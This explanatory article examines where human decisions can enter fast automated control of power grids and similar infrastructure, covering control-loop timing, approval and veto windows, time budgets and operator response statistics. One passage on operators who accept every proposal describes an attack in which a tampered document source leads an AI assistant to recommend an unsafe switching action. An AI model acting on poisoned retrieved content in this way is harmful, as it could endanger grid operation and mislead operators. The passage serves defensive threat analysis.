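# Human handoff points in fast automated control of critical infrastructure

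## Control loops and the speeds at which infrastructure runs

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, air traffic and financial markets. Automatic controls handle most of their moment-to-moment operation, and many act within milliseconds or seconds, before anyone could notice a problem. People still answer for the outcome, so engineers and regulators have to decide whether human decisions enter before, during or after an event. How much choice they have depends on how fast the controls run.

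The basic unit of automated control is the control loop, which repeatedly measures a system, compares the measurement with a target and adjusts the system to close the gap. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a manual for industrial control equipment from the US standards institute NIST, breaks the loop into parts. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the level in a tank. A controller compares the reading with the target, called the set point, and computes a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or circuit breaker, applies the correction to the process, the physical system being controlled.

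*Introduction*, the opening chapter of an engineering course on control, uses a person adjusting a shower as a first example of a control loop. The hand under the water is the sensor, the bather is the controller, the knob is the actuator and the plumbing is the process.

Each part of the loop adds delay. The hand takes a moment to register a change in temperature, and the bather needs more time to judge it and turn the knob. The pipes add the most delay, because water passing the knob must push out the cold water ahead of it before reaching the hand, and the cold pipes cool it until they warm up. Industrial loops often add a communication delay, since the sensor and the controller may be a hundred kilometres apart.

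Because of the delay, the controller acts on a reading that is already out of date. Suppose the bather sets the knob in proportion to the error:

knob setting = K × (desired temperature − felt temperature)

The gain, K, is how strongly the bather reacts. A larger K heats the water faster, but the water takes several seconds to travel from the knob to the bather's hand. A bather with a large K therefore leaves the knob on hot long after enough hot water is on its way, then overcorrects, and the water alternates between scalding and freezing. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to Karl Åström and Richard Murray's textbook on feedback, lists instability among the drawbacks of feedback in general. The usual fixes are to react more gently or to shorten the delay, and shortening the delay is a large part of why engineers take the person out of the loop. A thermometer replaces the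 hand, a small computer replaces the bather's judgement, a motor turns the knob, and the bather only chooses the temperature.

### Loops inside loops

Infrastructure runs on many such loops, nested inside one another. A fast inner loop might hold a pump at a given speed. A slower loop around it sets the speed needed to keep a reservoir at the right level, and a third, slower still, sets that level based on tomorrow's expected demand. Each outer loop supplies the set point for the loop inside it and has to run more slowly, because the inner loop needs time to settle before its result is meaningful. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. In its example of a control centre with several remote sites, the central computer requests data from the field devices at fixed intervals, such as 5 or 60 seconds. A fault that starts and ends between two requests is over before the control room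 receives any data on it, though an alarm may have come in.

An electricity grid has a particularly full set of these loops. Three quantities describe its condition: frequency, voltage and reactive power. Frequency is the number of cycles the alternating voltage completes per second, nominally 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe. It falls when consumption exceeds production, rises when production exceeds consumption, and in steady running is the same across the whole connected grid. Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through the wires, and it varies from place to place. Reactive power is the part of the power flow that moves back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment without doing net work. A local shortage of it lowers the voltage and a surplus raises it, so the *Nordic System Operation Agreement (SOA)* (2023), published by Fingrid, requires each grid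 company to balance it locally.

Fingrid runs Finland's transmission grid, which forms one connected system with the grids of Sweden, Norway and eastern Denmark. The table gives the speeds of the main control loops in that system. The reserve figures come from Fingrid's *Power system reserves* and the protection figures from its *Relay Protection of the Main Grid and Customer Connections*.

| Loop | What it does | How fast | What sets it off |
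|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays, 400 kV lines | Disconnect a short circuit | Within 0.1 s; about 0.25 s if a circuit breaker fails to open | Measurement on the spot |
| Fast frequency reserve | Adds power quickly when the grid has little inertia | 0.7 to 1.3 s | Frequency, measured on the spot |
| Primary frequency control, disturbances | Keeps frequency between 49.0 and 51.0 Hz | 86% of power in 7.5 s | Frequency, measured on the spot |
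| Primary frequency control, normal running | Evens out small fluctuations | About 63% of power in 1 min, 95% in 3 min | Frequency, measured on the spot |
| Secondary frequency control | Returns frequency to 50 Hz | 5 min | Automatic signal from the grid company |
| Dispatch | Covers expected imbalances at low cost | One run every 15 min; full power within 12.5 min of activation | An algorithm, or an operator's order |
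| Operator switching | Reconnects or rearranges parts of the network | Minutes | An operator's decision |

A protection relay measures the current and voltage on a line and trips a circuit breaker when they indicate a fault. The relay itself takes 16 to 32 milliseconds, according to *Thinking fast and slow* (Mathur, 2026). Fingrid's draft requirements for large electricity users (2025) give about 70 milliseconds as typical for 400 kV protection as a whole. Most of the difference is the time the mechanical breaker takes to separate its contacts and put out the arc between them.

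Frequency moves more slowly than a short circuit, thanks to inertia. The generators and turbines are heavy spinning machines, and when a power station drops out, the missing power at first comes out of their rotation, so they slow down. The initial rate of fall is

df/dt = −(f₀ × ΔP) / (2E)

where f₀ is the nominal frequency, ΔP the lost power and E the kinetic energy in all the machines together. The Nordic grid companies hold enough reserve to cover a sudden loss of up to 1,450 megawatts (MW). Take 150,000 megawatt-seconds for E, purely as an illustration. The frequency then falls by about 0.24 Hz per second, and with nothing to arrest it would pass 49.0 Hz, the lowest value the design allows after the loss of a single plant or link, in roughly four seconds. Halve the inertia and the time halves too.

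That arithmetic explains why the table's second row, the fast reserve, exists. Modig, Eriksson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Overview of Frequency Control in the Nordic Power System* that the Nordic companies introduced it in May 2020 because the kinetic energy is at times so low that primary control alone cannot respond fast enough. According to Fingrid's *Fast Frequency Reserve (FFR)*, a provider can choose to start at 49.7 Hz and reach full power within 1.3 seconds, at 49.6 Hz within 1.0 second, or at 49.5 Hz within 0.7 seconds. Primary control for disturbances also has speed requirements. According to Fingrid's *Frequency containment reserves (FCR products)*, a unit must reach 86% of its power in 7.5 seconds and by then have delivered as much energy as 3.2 seconds at full output. In both reserves, each unit measures the frequency at its own location and responds without a signal from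 the grid company.

In normal running, primary control works like the bather with gain K. The Nordic companies hold 600 MW for this and use all of it at a deviation of 0.1 Hz, so the gain is 6,000 MW per hertz, and a steady frequency of 49.95 Hz activates 300 MW. A purely proportional controller produces output only when there is an error, so the frequency stays at 49.95 Hz as long as those 300 MW are required. Secondary control removes the remaining error by adding up the deviation over time and adjusting power until the frequency is back at 50 Hz. Modig and colleagues describe a control signal that goes out every ten seconds. As the frequency recovers, the primary reserves ramp down and become available for the next fault.

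The shower problem also occurs at this scale. The same paper warns that speeding up a provider's response risks reducing the stability margin and making the frequency oscillate more.

People used to handle dispatch, and the reserve it draws on is still called the "manual frequency restoration reserve". In 2022 Modig and colleagues called it the only manual reserve in the Nordic countries, but by June 2025 an algorithm was choosing the bids. The Nordic Operations Development Group's *Nordic Balancing Philosophy* (2025) describes a run every 15 minutes that selects bids from power producers and consumers for the next 15 minutes. Svenska kraftnät, the Swedish grid company, allows 12.5 minutes for the reserve to respond, with 2.5 for preparation and 10 for ramping the power up or down.

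Operators still handle the exceptions. They can suspend a bid before the algorithm runs, order an activation between runs when a power station trips, and agree exchanges with a neighbouring grid company by telephone. They also do any switching that hasn't been automated. Fingrid's *Report on cross-border disturbance in Northern Finland completed* describes how a thunderstorm tripped a line to Sweden and left Finland running as an electrical island. The frequency dropped to 49.31 Hz and automatic reserves restored it within three minutes. Manual reconnection came after five minutes, when the dangerous part was over. The Nordic agreement allows 15 minutes after a single fault for the grid to return to its security limits, which leaves a little time for human judgement.

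### Three jobs for automation

Speed is only one way to sort these loops. They also do different jobs: protecting equipment, keeping the system stable, and saving money.

A protection system automatically disconnects or shuts down equipment to prevent damage. The relay on a 400 kV line is a clear example. Fingrid's 0.1-second limit also helps keep the grid stable, because a fault that lasts too long can throw generators out of step with one another.

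The stability job includes the frequency reserves and what the Nordic agreement calls system protection schemes, which detect abnormal conditions across the grid and take corrective actions that engineers chose beforehand. If the reserves fail to hold the frequency, automatic load shedding cuts off some customers to keep power on for the rest. The plan that Modig and colleagues describe has five steps, from 48.8 Hz down to 48.0 Hz, and each of the first four disconnects at least 5% of consumption. No operator has time to catch a failure in these systems, so their design has to guard against it. The Nordic rules for system protection schemes, published by ENTSO-E, the European association of grid companies, require redundant communication paths to follow geographically separate routes and forbid them to share a battery.

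Dispatch mostly saves money, by picking the cheapest available bids that the network can carry. It also does some work to keep the grid stable, because an operator may activate a more expensive bid out of price order to relieve an overloaded line. A poor choice among bids usually costs money and can be corrected in a later run, whereas the response to a short circuit has to be right the first time.

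Protecting equipment can conflict with keeping the grid stable. A generator that disconnects at low frequency protects itself but worsens the grid's power shortage. Large consumers create a newer version of this conflict. Fingrid's 2025 draft warns that data centres, which have strict low-voltage protection, will disconnect during voltage dips that power plants have to ride through. Each data centre would be correctly protecting its own computers, but together they could remove a large load in a fraction of a second and raise the grid's frequency.

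### Where AI sits

Engineers often locate control functions with the Purdue model, which sorts an industrial site's equipment into numbered levels. Level 0 holds the sensors and actuators. Level 1 holds the local controllers that run a single machine or line. Level 2 holds the supervisory systems and screens through which operators watch a process. Level 3 covers the whole site, including its archive of past measurements. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. The grid loops fit this scheme only roughly, but relays and local frequency controllers clearly belong near the bottom, and the control room's tools belong in the middle.

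*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, uses the model's levels to show where AI is currently used. Machine-learning models, which learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, typically work at levels 0 to 3. At level 1, some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads. At level 2, models look for early signs of failing equipment and alert the operator. At level 3, they predict maintenance needs and recommend actions. Large language models, which take instructions and respond in ordinary language, are typically used at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from lower levels.

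Timing partly explains this pattern. CISA notes that AI systems may be too slow for the strict deadlines of industrial control, and it advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. More ambitious designs also leave the fastest layer unchanged. Mathur, an engineer at Siemens, proposes AI agents that would work across the grid's timescales, coordinated by a central agent. In the proposal's fault-handling example, the relay still trips by itself, and the central agent then works out how to isolate the damaged section and reroute power. This work takes minutes, and much of it falls within the timescale on which operators now act.

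In its list of design considerations, NIST notes that human oversight and control are essential in most safety-critical operations, but also that people may be unable to meet the timing requirements reliably, so automatic controllers may be necessary. Both points apply to the same equipment on the Nordic grid. Nobody can intervene in the tenth of a second a relay takes to act, but engineers chose the threshold at which it trips, and an operator may have to reconnect the line. Which of these loops can include a person, and in what role?

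## What a handoff point is and the forms it takes

A handoff point is the moment and the layer of control at which authority passes between a person and a machine. When a power line short-circuits, for example, a relay at the protection layer clears the fault without an operator's input, but a few minutes later an operator at the switching layer may decide whether to reconnect the line. Whether a person is in control of the grid therefore depends on the layer and the moment.

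One person can hold several kinds of authority over the same machine. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), which classifies how people take part in running AI systems, uses a self-driving car as an example. The car waits for the driver to confirm each lane change. It picks its own route, but the driver can overrule it. In an emergency it brakes too fast for the driver to correct, though the driver may have adjusted beforehand how readily it brakes.

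A handoff is a form of traded control, in which a person or a computer hands a task to the other. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, distinguished this from shared control, in which both work on the same task at the same time. Trading can go wrong in ways that sharing doesn't, for instance when neither side has the task.

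### Six forms, in order of time

In an invented example, a transmission line is carrying too much power and will overheat in ten minutes. A controller can relieve it by ordering a power station to cut its output. A human decision can enter this process in six ways.

| Form | When the person decides | What the person knows | What the person can change | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
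| Advance authorisation | Before the event, perhaps years before | Studies and forecasts, but not the event itself | What the machine may do, and within which limits | The existing settings stay in force |
| Approval | During the event, before the machine acts | The current readings and the proposed action | Whether the action happens | The machine waits |
| Veto window | During the event, before the machine acts | The same, for as long as the window lasts | Whether the action happens | The action goes ahead |
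| Takeover | During the event, usually at the machine's request | What the screens and the handover message convey | Everything the machine was controlling | It depends on the design |
| Override | During the event, whenever the person sees a reason | Whatever the person has noticed unprompted | Whether and how the machine continues | The machine carries on |
| Return of control | After an automatic action | The result, and the records of what happened | The recovery, and the settings for next time | The system stays as the automation left it |

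With advance authorisation, an engineer decides beforehand what the controller may do, such as cutting up to 200 MW whenever the line passes 110% of its rating. The engineer has plenty of time to think but has to guess the conditions in which the controller will act. The other forms depend on advance authorisation more than the table suggests, because somebody must also decide in advance how long a veto window lasts, or what the controller does when nobody answers a request to take over.

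Approval and the veto window can look identical on the screen. In both, the controller might propose cutting a power station's output by 150 MW to relieve an overheating line, and the operator has a button to press. Under approval, the controller acts only if the operator presses the button, whereas under a 60-second veto window it acts unless the operator presses it in that time. If the operator is busy with another alarm, approval leaves the line heating up, while the veto window cuts output that the operator might have known was needed elsewhere. The choice between the two therefore depends on whether it is worse to miss a good action or to carry out a bad one. It matters most when the control room is busiest, because that is when the operator is most likely not to respond in time.

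In a takeover, the controller hands the overload to the operator, perhaps because it has lost a measurement. The operator can change more than under approval or a veto, but may have had very little preparation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI systems that act in the physical world, lists what the handover should communicate: the current state, the hazard, the task in progress, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time remaining. It also calls for a record of when authority changed and whether the recipient actually assumed control. Without that, the controller could switch off while the operator doesn't know they are now responsible, and the line would keep heating up. To allow for an operator who does nothing, a good design would keep the controller running until the operator accepts control, or switch to a simpler, well-tested fallback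 controller.

Nothing prompts an override, so the operator has to notice the problem first. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of intervention in continuous control, some subtler than pressing a stop button. A user can interrupt the automation for a fixed time or until the situation changes, take over the detailed control, or temporarily alter the data, thresholds or rules it works with. In the example, an operator who distrusts the controller's choice could bar it from using one power station for the next hour and leave the rest running. The paper also includes changing the rules for a future time slot, which amounts to a new advance authorisation made mid-shift.

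Return of control comes last. If nobody relieves the line, its protection system may trip it, and the operator then takes back control of a grid with one line fewer. The operator has better information than anyone had during the event, and usually more time, but can no longer prevent the trip. The grid is stable again but weaker, so another fault could do more damage, even though doing nothing can look harmless. After reviewing the records, an engineer may change the 110% threshold, which is an advance authorisation for the next event.

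### Levels, stages and loops

Sheridan and Verplank also produced the best-known scale for dividing work between people and computers, which has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts alone. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) uses a version in which the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 allows the person "a restricted time to veto" before it acts.

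That phrase brings time into the scale without specifying how much, so a two-second window and a two-hour window are both level 6. The scale describes a system only while its arrangement stays the same, so it doesn't cover a takeover, which is a move from one level to another, often in a hurry. Many of the difficult moments in a control room come during such changes.

Baum and Laux have a different complaint, which is that the step from level 5 to level 6 looks like another small increment of automation but changes the kind of causal role the person has. Under approval, the person is a "gate", and no action occurs without them. A veto window makes them a "switch", able to divert a process that otherwise runs on its own. In the example of the overheating line, if the operator is busy elsewhere, the system does nothing under approval but acts under a veto window.

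Parasuraman and colleagues improved on the single scale by applying it separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. An AI model that monitors sensors and flags anomalies, for example, automates much of the first two and little of the last two. This describes what the machine does much better, but it barely distinguishes a relay from the Nordic dispatch algorithm, because both gather data, analyse it, choose an action and start it without waiting for a person. An operator has time to step in before a dispatch run, but nobody can stop a relay's trip once a fault has begun.

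The most common labels are even looser. Usually, "in the loop" means the machine needs a person's input before it can act, "on the loop" means it acts by itself while a person may step in, and "out of the loop" means it runs without a person. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, apply these labels to critical infrastructure and add "in command" for people who set the goals and limits. They suggest full automation for balancing loads within milliseconds, a person on the loop for steady operation, in the loop for high-consequence decisions such as restoring service, and in command for crises.

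They count response time among the factors that should guide the choice, and they expect systems to combine modes or switch between them. Even so, the categories conflict in cases like clearing a short circuit, a high-consequence decision that points to a person in the loop but has to happen too fast for one. "In command" should also not be reserved for crises, because someone has to set the limits for automated controls that act within milliseconds, and that should be done during normal operation.

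In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that the loop metaphor hides what people actually do. An early drawing by Sheridan's group showed a literal loop, in which signals travelled from a machine's sensors to its actuators through a person. Later research on automation often meant a loop of information, as when a colleague keeps you "in the loop" by telling you the news, normally without expecting you to act on it. A control room operator can be in the loop in the first sense, with every right to act, but not in the second, because they have lost track of what the system is doing. Researchers who study operators call that state "out of the loop". They use the phrase to describe a person's understanding, whereas Sharma and Pursiainen use it to describe a design.

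The labels can also mark stages of trust. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, one practitioner supports keeping a person in the loop in the energy industry at first, then gradually releasing them as confidence in the system builds. Growing confidence may be a good reason to drop an approval step, but it doesn't change the speed of the process, so if a fault leaves no time for approval, that is true from the first day of operation.

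Of these schemes, Baum and Laux's comes closest to handling time. They divide the corrective, on-the-loop role into three modes. Synchronous oversight means watching live and intervening at once; asynchronous oversight means reviewing decisions later and changing how the system behaves in future; anticipatory oversight means setting limits beforehand. The first two differ in whether the person can intervene before a decision takes effect, however long that takes, so a batch of decisions that waits overnight for a reviewer still counts as synchronous. The modes place human involvement before, during or after, but give no durations. Whether a particular window is long enough depends on the time budget of the process, which is the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and the point of no return.

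### Nominal authority and effective control

A person has nominal authority when the rules and equipment allow them to intervene, and effective control when intervening could change the outcome. In *SoK*, a review of AI security risks in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn that nominal authority may not guarantee effective control during an incident. Their reasons include machines that act faster than people can check and approve, brittle handoffs and delayed overrides.

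Some researchers propose judging a safeguard by its detection-to-containment latency. This is the time from when the AI begins to behave unsafely, or when the incident begins, until someone confirms that the response worked. It includes the time equipment takes to detect the problem and the time people take to check the alert, interpret it, escalate it, approve a response and carry it out. The researchers note that security research mostly evaluates the detector. But an alarm raised within a millisecond is little help to an operator who can't tell how to respond to it.

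Operators need more than time to intervene. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, an emergency button gives little protection if the operator lacks information, training or physical access to it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, sorts such conditions into two groups. Oversight capability covers people's authority, skill, willingness to act, grasp of the situation and coordination with one another. Intervention feasibility is whether an action is available that would address the risk in the present circumstances. A company that writes "the operator may intervene at any time" into its procedures gives the operator authority, but the rule doesn't secure any of the other conditions.

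Effective control is also always control over a particular outcome, and an operator can lose it while keeping the same formal authority. During the first eight minutes, the operator with the overheating line may be able to prevent the overload from tripping it. In the ninth, a power station can no longer cut its output fast enough, so the operator can only prepare for the loss of the line, even though the available controls haven't changed.

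### Three hard cases

A relay whose threshold an engineer set years ago still has a handoff point, even though the engineer may have retired and nobody in the control room can affect the relay during a fault. The handoff happened at the protection layer when the engineer put the setting into service, and it took the form of advance authorisation.

Whether anyone has effective control now depends on what has happened since. Baum and Laux face the same problem with emergency braking, since every design decision constrains what a machine does later and they don't want to call all of it oversight. They count a choice as oversight only if it concerns a process in live use, it is fitted to the particular place where the system works, and people can inspect the results and revise it. The last condition matters most to them, because a choice that nobody can revisit is just design.

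By that standard, a relay setting qualifies as long as engineers can check it against the present grid and change it. They then have effective control over how the relay handles the next fault, though not over a fault in progress. A setting that engineers could change but no one has reviewed in fifteen years is worse than the definition suggests. Engineers still have formal authority over it, but the grid around the relay may have gained data centres and lost heavy generators. Nobody knows whether the original decision still makes sense, and it stays in force by default.

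In the second case, an operator has a stop button and half a second to use it. Someone with a finger on the button, waiting for one known signal, might manage it. But half a second is too short for an operator on an ordinary shift to notice the action, judge that it is wrong and reach the button, and for the equipment then to respond.

The operator with half a second has nominal authority but no effective control over this action, yet it is hard to exclude them with a purely causal definition. Baum and Laux count a person as on the loop if their intervention could, in some possible course of events, prevent or change the decision, and a lucky press would satisfy that. To handle such cases, they deny that the driver meaningfully oversees emergency braking in real time, because it happens too fast. They also reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor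 and intervene, and placed so that doing so substantially reduces the risk.

The button may still be worth having, because an operator who can't stop the first in a series of bad commands from the controller may well stop the fourth. But designers may count the button as protection against the first command too, and leave out the limits set in advance that could have blocked it.

The last and hardest case is an operator who accepts every proposal an AI makes, say 400 in a year. No proposal takes effect without the operator's approval, there is enough time to read each one, and the refuse button works. The operator has effective control on the plain definition, because refusing would change the outcome, but that definition seems insufficient here. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which adopts Baum and Laux's scheme, states that a gate people pass as a matter of routine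 provides no oversight.

The record of 400 acceptances doesn't show whether this happened. If all 400 proposals were sound, a careful operator and a careless one would have left the same record, because they would have differed only in how they handled a bad proposal. Baum and Laux similarly point out that a supervisor who watches closely and never steps in changes none of the actual decisions, but would have stopped a defective one. To find out which kind of operator it has, a grid company would have to observe how the operator responds to bad proposals, most safely by planting some in a simulator.

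If the operator accepts those too, the operator may be unable to tell good proposals from bad. Thapa and colleagues describe how this could happen on a grid. An attacker tampers with a document source that an AI assistant uses, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and an operator short of time accepts it because it looks consistent with procedure. If everything the operator knows about the situation comes through the same assistant, the operator has nothing to check the recommendation against. This operator lacks effective control because of too little information rather than too little time, and needs a separate source of information, such as raw measurements from the line.

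The other explanation is that the operator could tell but has stopped looking, perhaps because the previous 399 were fine. This operator has effective control but isn't using it. Another screen of measurements probably won't help, but sending fewer proposals might, if a person's judgement is likely to make a difference to those that remain. Until something changes, every proposal goes through after a short delay, just as it would with a veto window that nobody uses.

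## The time budget for a human decision

An operator can prevent a harm only if the whole response fits into the time budget. The response has seven parts, which mostly happen one after another:

detection + communication + noticing + diagnosis + decision + execution + plant response < time budget

It takes time for a sensor to detect a problem and for the reading or alarm to reach the control room. The operator then has to notice the reading or alarm, work out what is wrong, choose a response and carry it out. After that, the plant takes time to respond, because valves don't close instantly and power stations can't cut their output instantly.

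The line that overheats in ten minutes allows 600 seconds for the whole response. Suppose the reading reaches the control room after 30 seconds and the operator notices it 60 seconds later. Diagnosis takes 120 seconds, the decision 60, and a call to the power station another 60. The station then needs 120 seconds to reduce its output. The total is 450 seconds, which leaves 150 to spare. If the company's procedures also require a supervisor's permission, and the supervisor takes three minutes to answer, the total rises to 630 seconds and the line trips, even though everyone did their job correctly.

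The time the plant takes to respond is the easiest part of the budget to forget. IDHEAS-ECA, the US nuclear regulator's (NRC) method for estimating how often operators fail, counts the time required until the plant reaches the desired condition, not just until someone opens a valve or starts a pump. If operators have to cool a reactor and reduce its pressure, for example, starting the cooldown is usually the short part, and the permitted cooling rate determines how long the rest takes.

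The time budget also depends on the cause of the problem, so one alarm can have several budgets. *Determining the Effectiveness of the Human Safeguard*, a conference paper on chemical plant safety, describes a review team looking at a vessel with a pressure alarm. If the outlet is blocked, the operator has enough time to respond. But if someone has left open a bypass on the fuel gas line, the vessel exceeds its maximum allowable pressure in under 60 seconds. A team that checks only the blocked outlet will wrongly count the alarm as protection against both causes.

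Chemical engineers use a related quantity, the process safety time, which PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) defines as the time from the initial failure until the equipment reaches its design limit. That limit is a cautious substitute for the point of no return, since equipment doesn't necessarily break on reaching it. An automatic trip has to act before the limit, so its set point is lower, and the operator's alarm is usually set lower still. An operator who wants to avoid a shutdown therefore has only the time between the alarm and the trip, which may be a small part of the process safety time.

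### How quickly a grid uses up its budget

Engineers often write the kinetic energy of a grid's machines, E in the earlier formula for falling frequency, as H × S. The formula then becomes

initial rate of fall = (f₀ × ΔP) / (2 × H × S)

As before, f₀ is the nominal frequency and ΔP is the lost power. S is the total rated capacity of the connected machines. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds their stored kinetic energy could supply power at that capacity.

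Suppose a 50 Hz grid with 30 gigawatts (GW) of capacity and an H of 4 seconds loses 1 GW. The frequency falls at 50 × 1 / (2 × 4 × 30), or about 0.21 Hz per second. If nothing responded and the rate stayed the same, it would reach 49 Hz in about 4.8 seconds. With 2 GW lost and an H of 2 seconds, the rate is four times as high, about 0.83 Hz per second, and the frequency reaches 49 Hz in about 1.2 seconds.

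Neither figure allows enough time for the seven parts of a human response. If the control room receives data every five seconds, the frequency could fall below 49 Hz before the first reading arrives.

The first example has 4 × 30 = 120 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy. This was also the minimum inertia that the grid company NESO had to keep on the British grid, expressed as 120 gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA·s, an equivalent unit) in the energy regulator Ofgem's ruling, *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025). NESO wanted to lower the minimum to 102 GVA·s and estimated that this would save about £96 million a year. For a 1 GW loss, the formula gives 3.8 seconds to reach 49.2 Hz at the existing minimum and 3.3 seconds at the proposed one.

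That half-second is significant for a battery's response but makes no difference to what an operator can do. Bell (2026) explains in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, which Ofgem commissioned, that a grid doesn't strictly need inertia. Any store of energy will do if it is large enough and can act quickly enough, and NESO has been using batteries in this way.

Engineers and regulators make the decisions about those seconds well in advance, and they have spent more than a year on NESO's proposal. NESO published it in March 2025. After two rounds of consultation, Ofgem directed in December that the change should not go ahead yet, partly because it wanted clearer evidence that the simulations matched real events. NESO has since argued again that 102 GVA·s would not materially increase the risk.

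### The chance of being late

Response times vary from one occasion to the next, so a single estimate can mislead. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024) warn in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* that a single estimate can hide the risk from differences between crews and conditions. It is better to estimate how likely the response is to exceed the time budget.

Response times tend to bunch around a typical value, with a long tail of slow ones. Nobody can respond much faster than usual, but an operator who is on the phone or misreads the problem can be far slower. A lognormal distribution has this shape. It means that the logarithm of the response time follows the familiar bell curve, and the chance of being late is

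P(late) = 1 − Φ( ln(B / m) / σ )

where m is the median response time, σ is the standard deviation of its logarithm, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. B is the part of the time budget left for the operator after subtracting the delays in the equipment.

The table shows the result for a median of 60 seconds and two values of σ. The median and the larger σ are only illustrations, because measured response times depend heavily on the task.

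| Time left for the operator | Late if σ = 0.8 | Late if σ = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 s | 2% | About 1 in 200 million |
| 90 s | 31% | 7% |
| 20 s | 92% | Over 99.9% |

With a median response time of one minute and σ at 0.8, an operator given 90 seconds would be late almost one time in three. A designer who compared averages would miss this, because the average response takes 83 seconds. To be late only one time in a hundred, the operator needs nearly six and a half minutes.

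The smaller σ comes from nuclear power. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory fitted several distributions to nuclear operators' completion times and found that the lognormal fitted best. The NRC offers their value of 0.28 for actions inside the control room, but warns that it may be too optimistic for work elsewhere in the plant. It may also be too optimistic for an operator on a quiet night shift who isn't expecting anything. A figure like 1 in 200 million is unreliable because operators are away from the desk far more often than that.

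The slowest responses can also show a company what to fix. *InSight-R* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) recorded how operators worked through procedures in a simulated nuclear control room, and traced sequences of actions that took unusually long or had many errors to particular elements on the screen. If a badly placed button causes much of the delay, moving it will reduce the delay more than telling operators to hurry.

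An operator can also act in time and do the wrong thing. IDHEAS-ECA combines the two chances as

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − P(late)) × (1 − P(error))

If an operator is late 2% of the time and makes an error 5% of the time, about 7% of responses fail. Cutting the time budget can raise both numbers, because operators have less time to respond and make more mistakes under pressure. The method counts those extra mistakes as errors and calculates lateness as if operators worked at their normal pace.

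### Delay in continuous control

Some tasks require continual small corrections, such as holding an aircraft level. Delay makes the pilot overcorrect, just as people turn a shower tap too far when the water is slow to change temperature.

The crossover model, developed by the engineer Duane McRuer, shows how much delay such a loop can bear. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots (2019)* describes it as one of the best-known models of how pilots behave. McRuer found that pilots adapt to the aircraft, reacting strongly to a sluggish one and gently to a lively one. As a result, pilot and aircraft together behave in much the same way across many aircraft:

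Y_h × Y_p ≈ ω_c × e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

Y_h is the pilot's response and Y_p is the aircraft's. The frequency of the swing is ω, in radians per second, and j is the square root of −1. The effective delay, τ, includes lags in the pilot's nerves and muscles and delays in transmission, according to *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model (2020)*. The crossover frequency, ω_c, marks the fastest swing the loop can deal with. The correction is larger than the error for swings below this frequency and smaller for swings above it.

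The stability limit follows from adding up the lags. The 1/(jω) part puts the correction a quarter of a cycle behind the error, or π/2 radians. The delay adds another ωτ. If the total reaches half a cycle, or π, a push meant to oppose the swing arrives just in time to reinforce it. At the crossover frequency the correction is as large as the error, so a lag of half a cycle there would keep the swing going forever. The loop is therefore stable only if

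ω_c × τ < π/2

A full cycle at the crossover frequency lasts 2π/ω_c seconds and has to be longer than 4τ, where τ is the loop's delay. The loop therefore can't correct oscillations with periods shorter than about four times its delay. A sensible designer would leave a wide margin, for instance by allowing eight times the delay.

| Delay | For example | Shortest correctable period, at the limit | With a factor of two in hand |
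|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | An electronic controller next to the equipment | 0.02 s | 0.04 s |
| 0.3 s | An attentive person steering by hand | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
| 60 s | An operator working from screens and alarms | 4 min | 8 min |

Suppose power starts to oscillate between two regions of a grid with a period of three seconds. The electronic controller can damp the oscillation easily. A person with a 0.3-second delay might manage it with some practice and no other tasks. The operator with a 60-second delay would be responding to a swing from twenty cycles earlier, and would be about as likely to strengthen the oscillation as to weaken it.

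That operator can still help, for example by reducing the flow between the regions or switching off a faulty controller that is driving the swing. These are single actions, so they have to fit the time budget but don't have to keep pace with the oscillation.

The four-minute figure is only a rough guide, because the model describes a person tracking an error continuously under normal conditions and holds only near the crossover frequency. Control room operators act in steps, often minutes apart. The figure still helps explain why people could run the Nordic dispatch, with its 15-minute periods, but could not have done the work of the primary frequency reserves.

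### When a veto window is worth the wait

A veto window uses part of the time budget to give a person a chance to stop a mistake. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposed an expected-value test for choosing between a person and a machine to detect failures. The test weighs how often each would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how much harm those errors do, and how common failures are. A similar calculation works for deciding whether to include a veto window.

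Let p be the chance that the machine's proposed action is wrong, and L the loss that a wrong action causes. Without a window, the expected loss from wrong actions is p × L. With a window, the operator catches a fraction c of them in time, so the loss falls to p × (1 − c) × L. But waiting has a cost, W, and the operator will sometimes veto an action that was right. If that happens to a fraction v of the right actions, and each wrong veto costs M, the expected cost is (1 − p) × v × M. The window is worth having if

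p × c × L > W + (1 − p) × v × M

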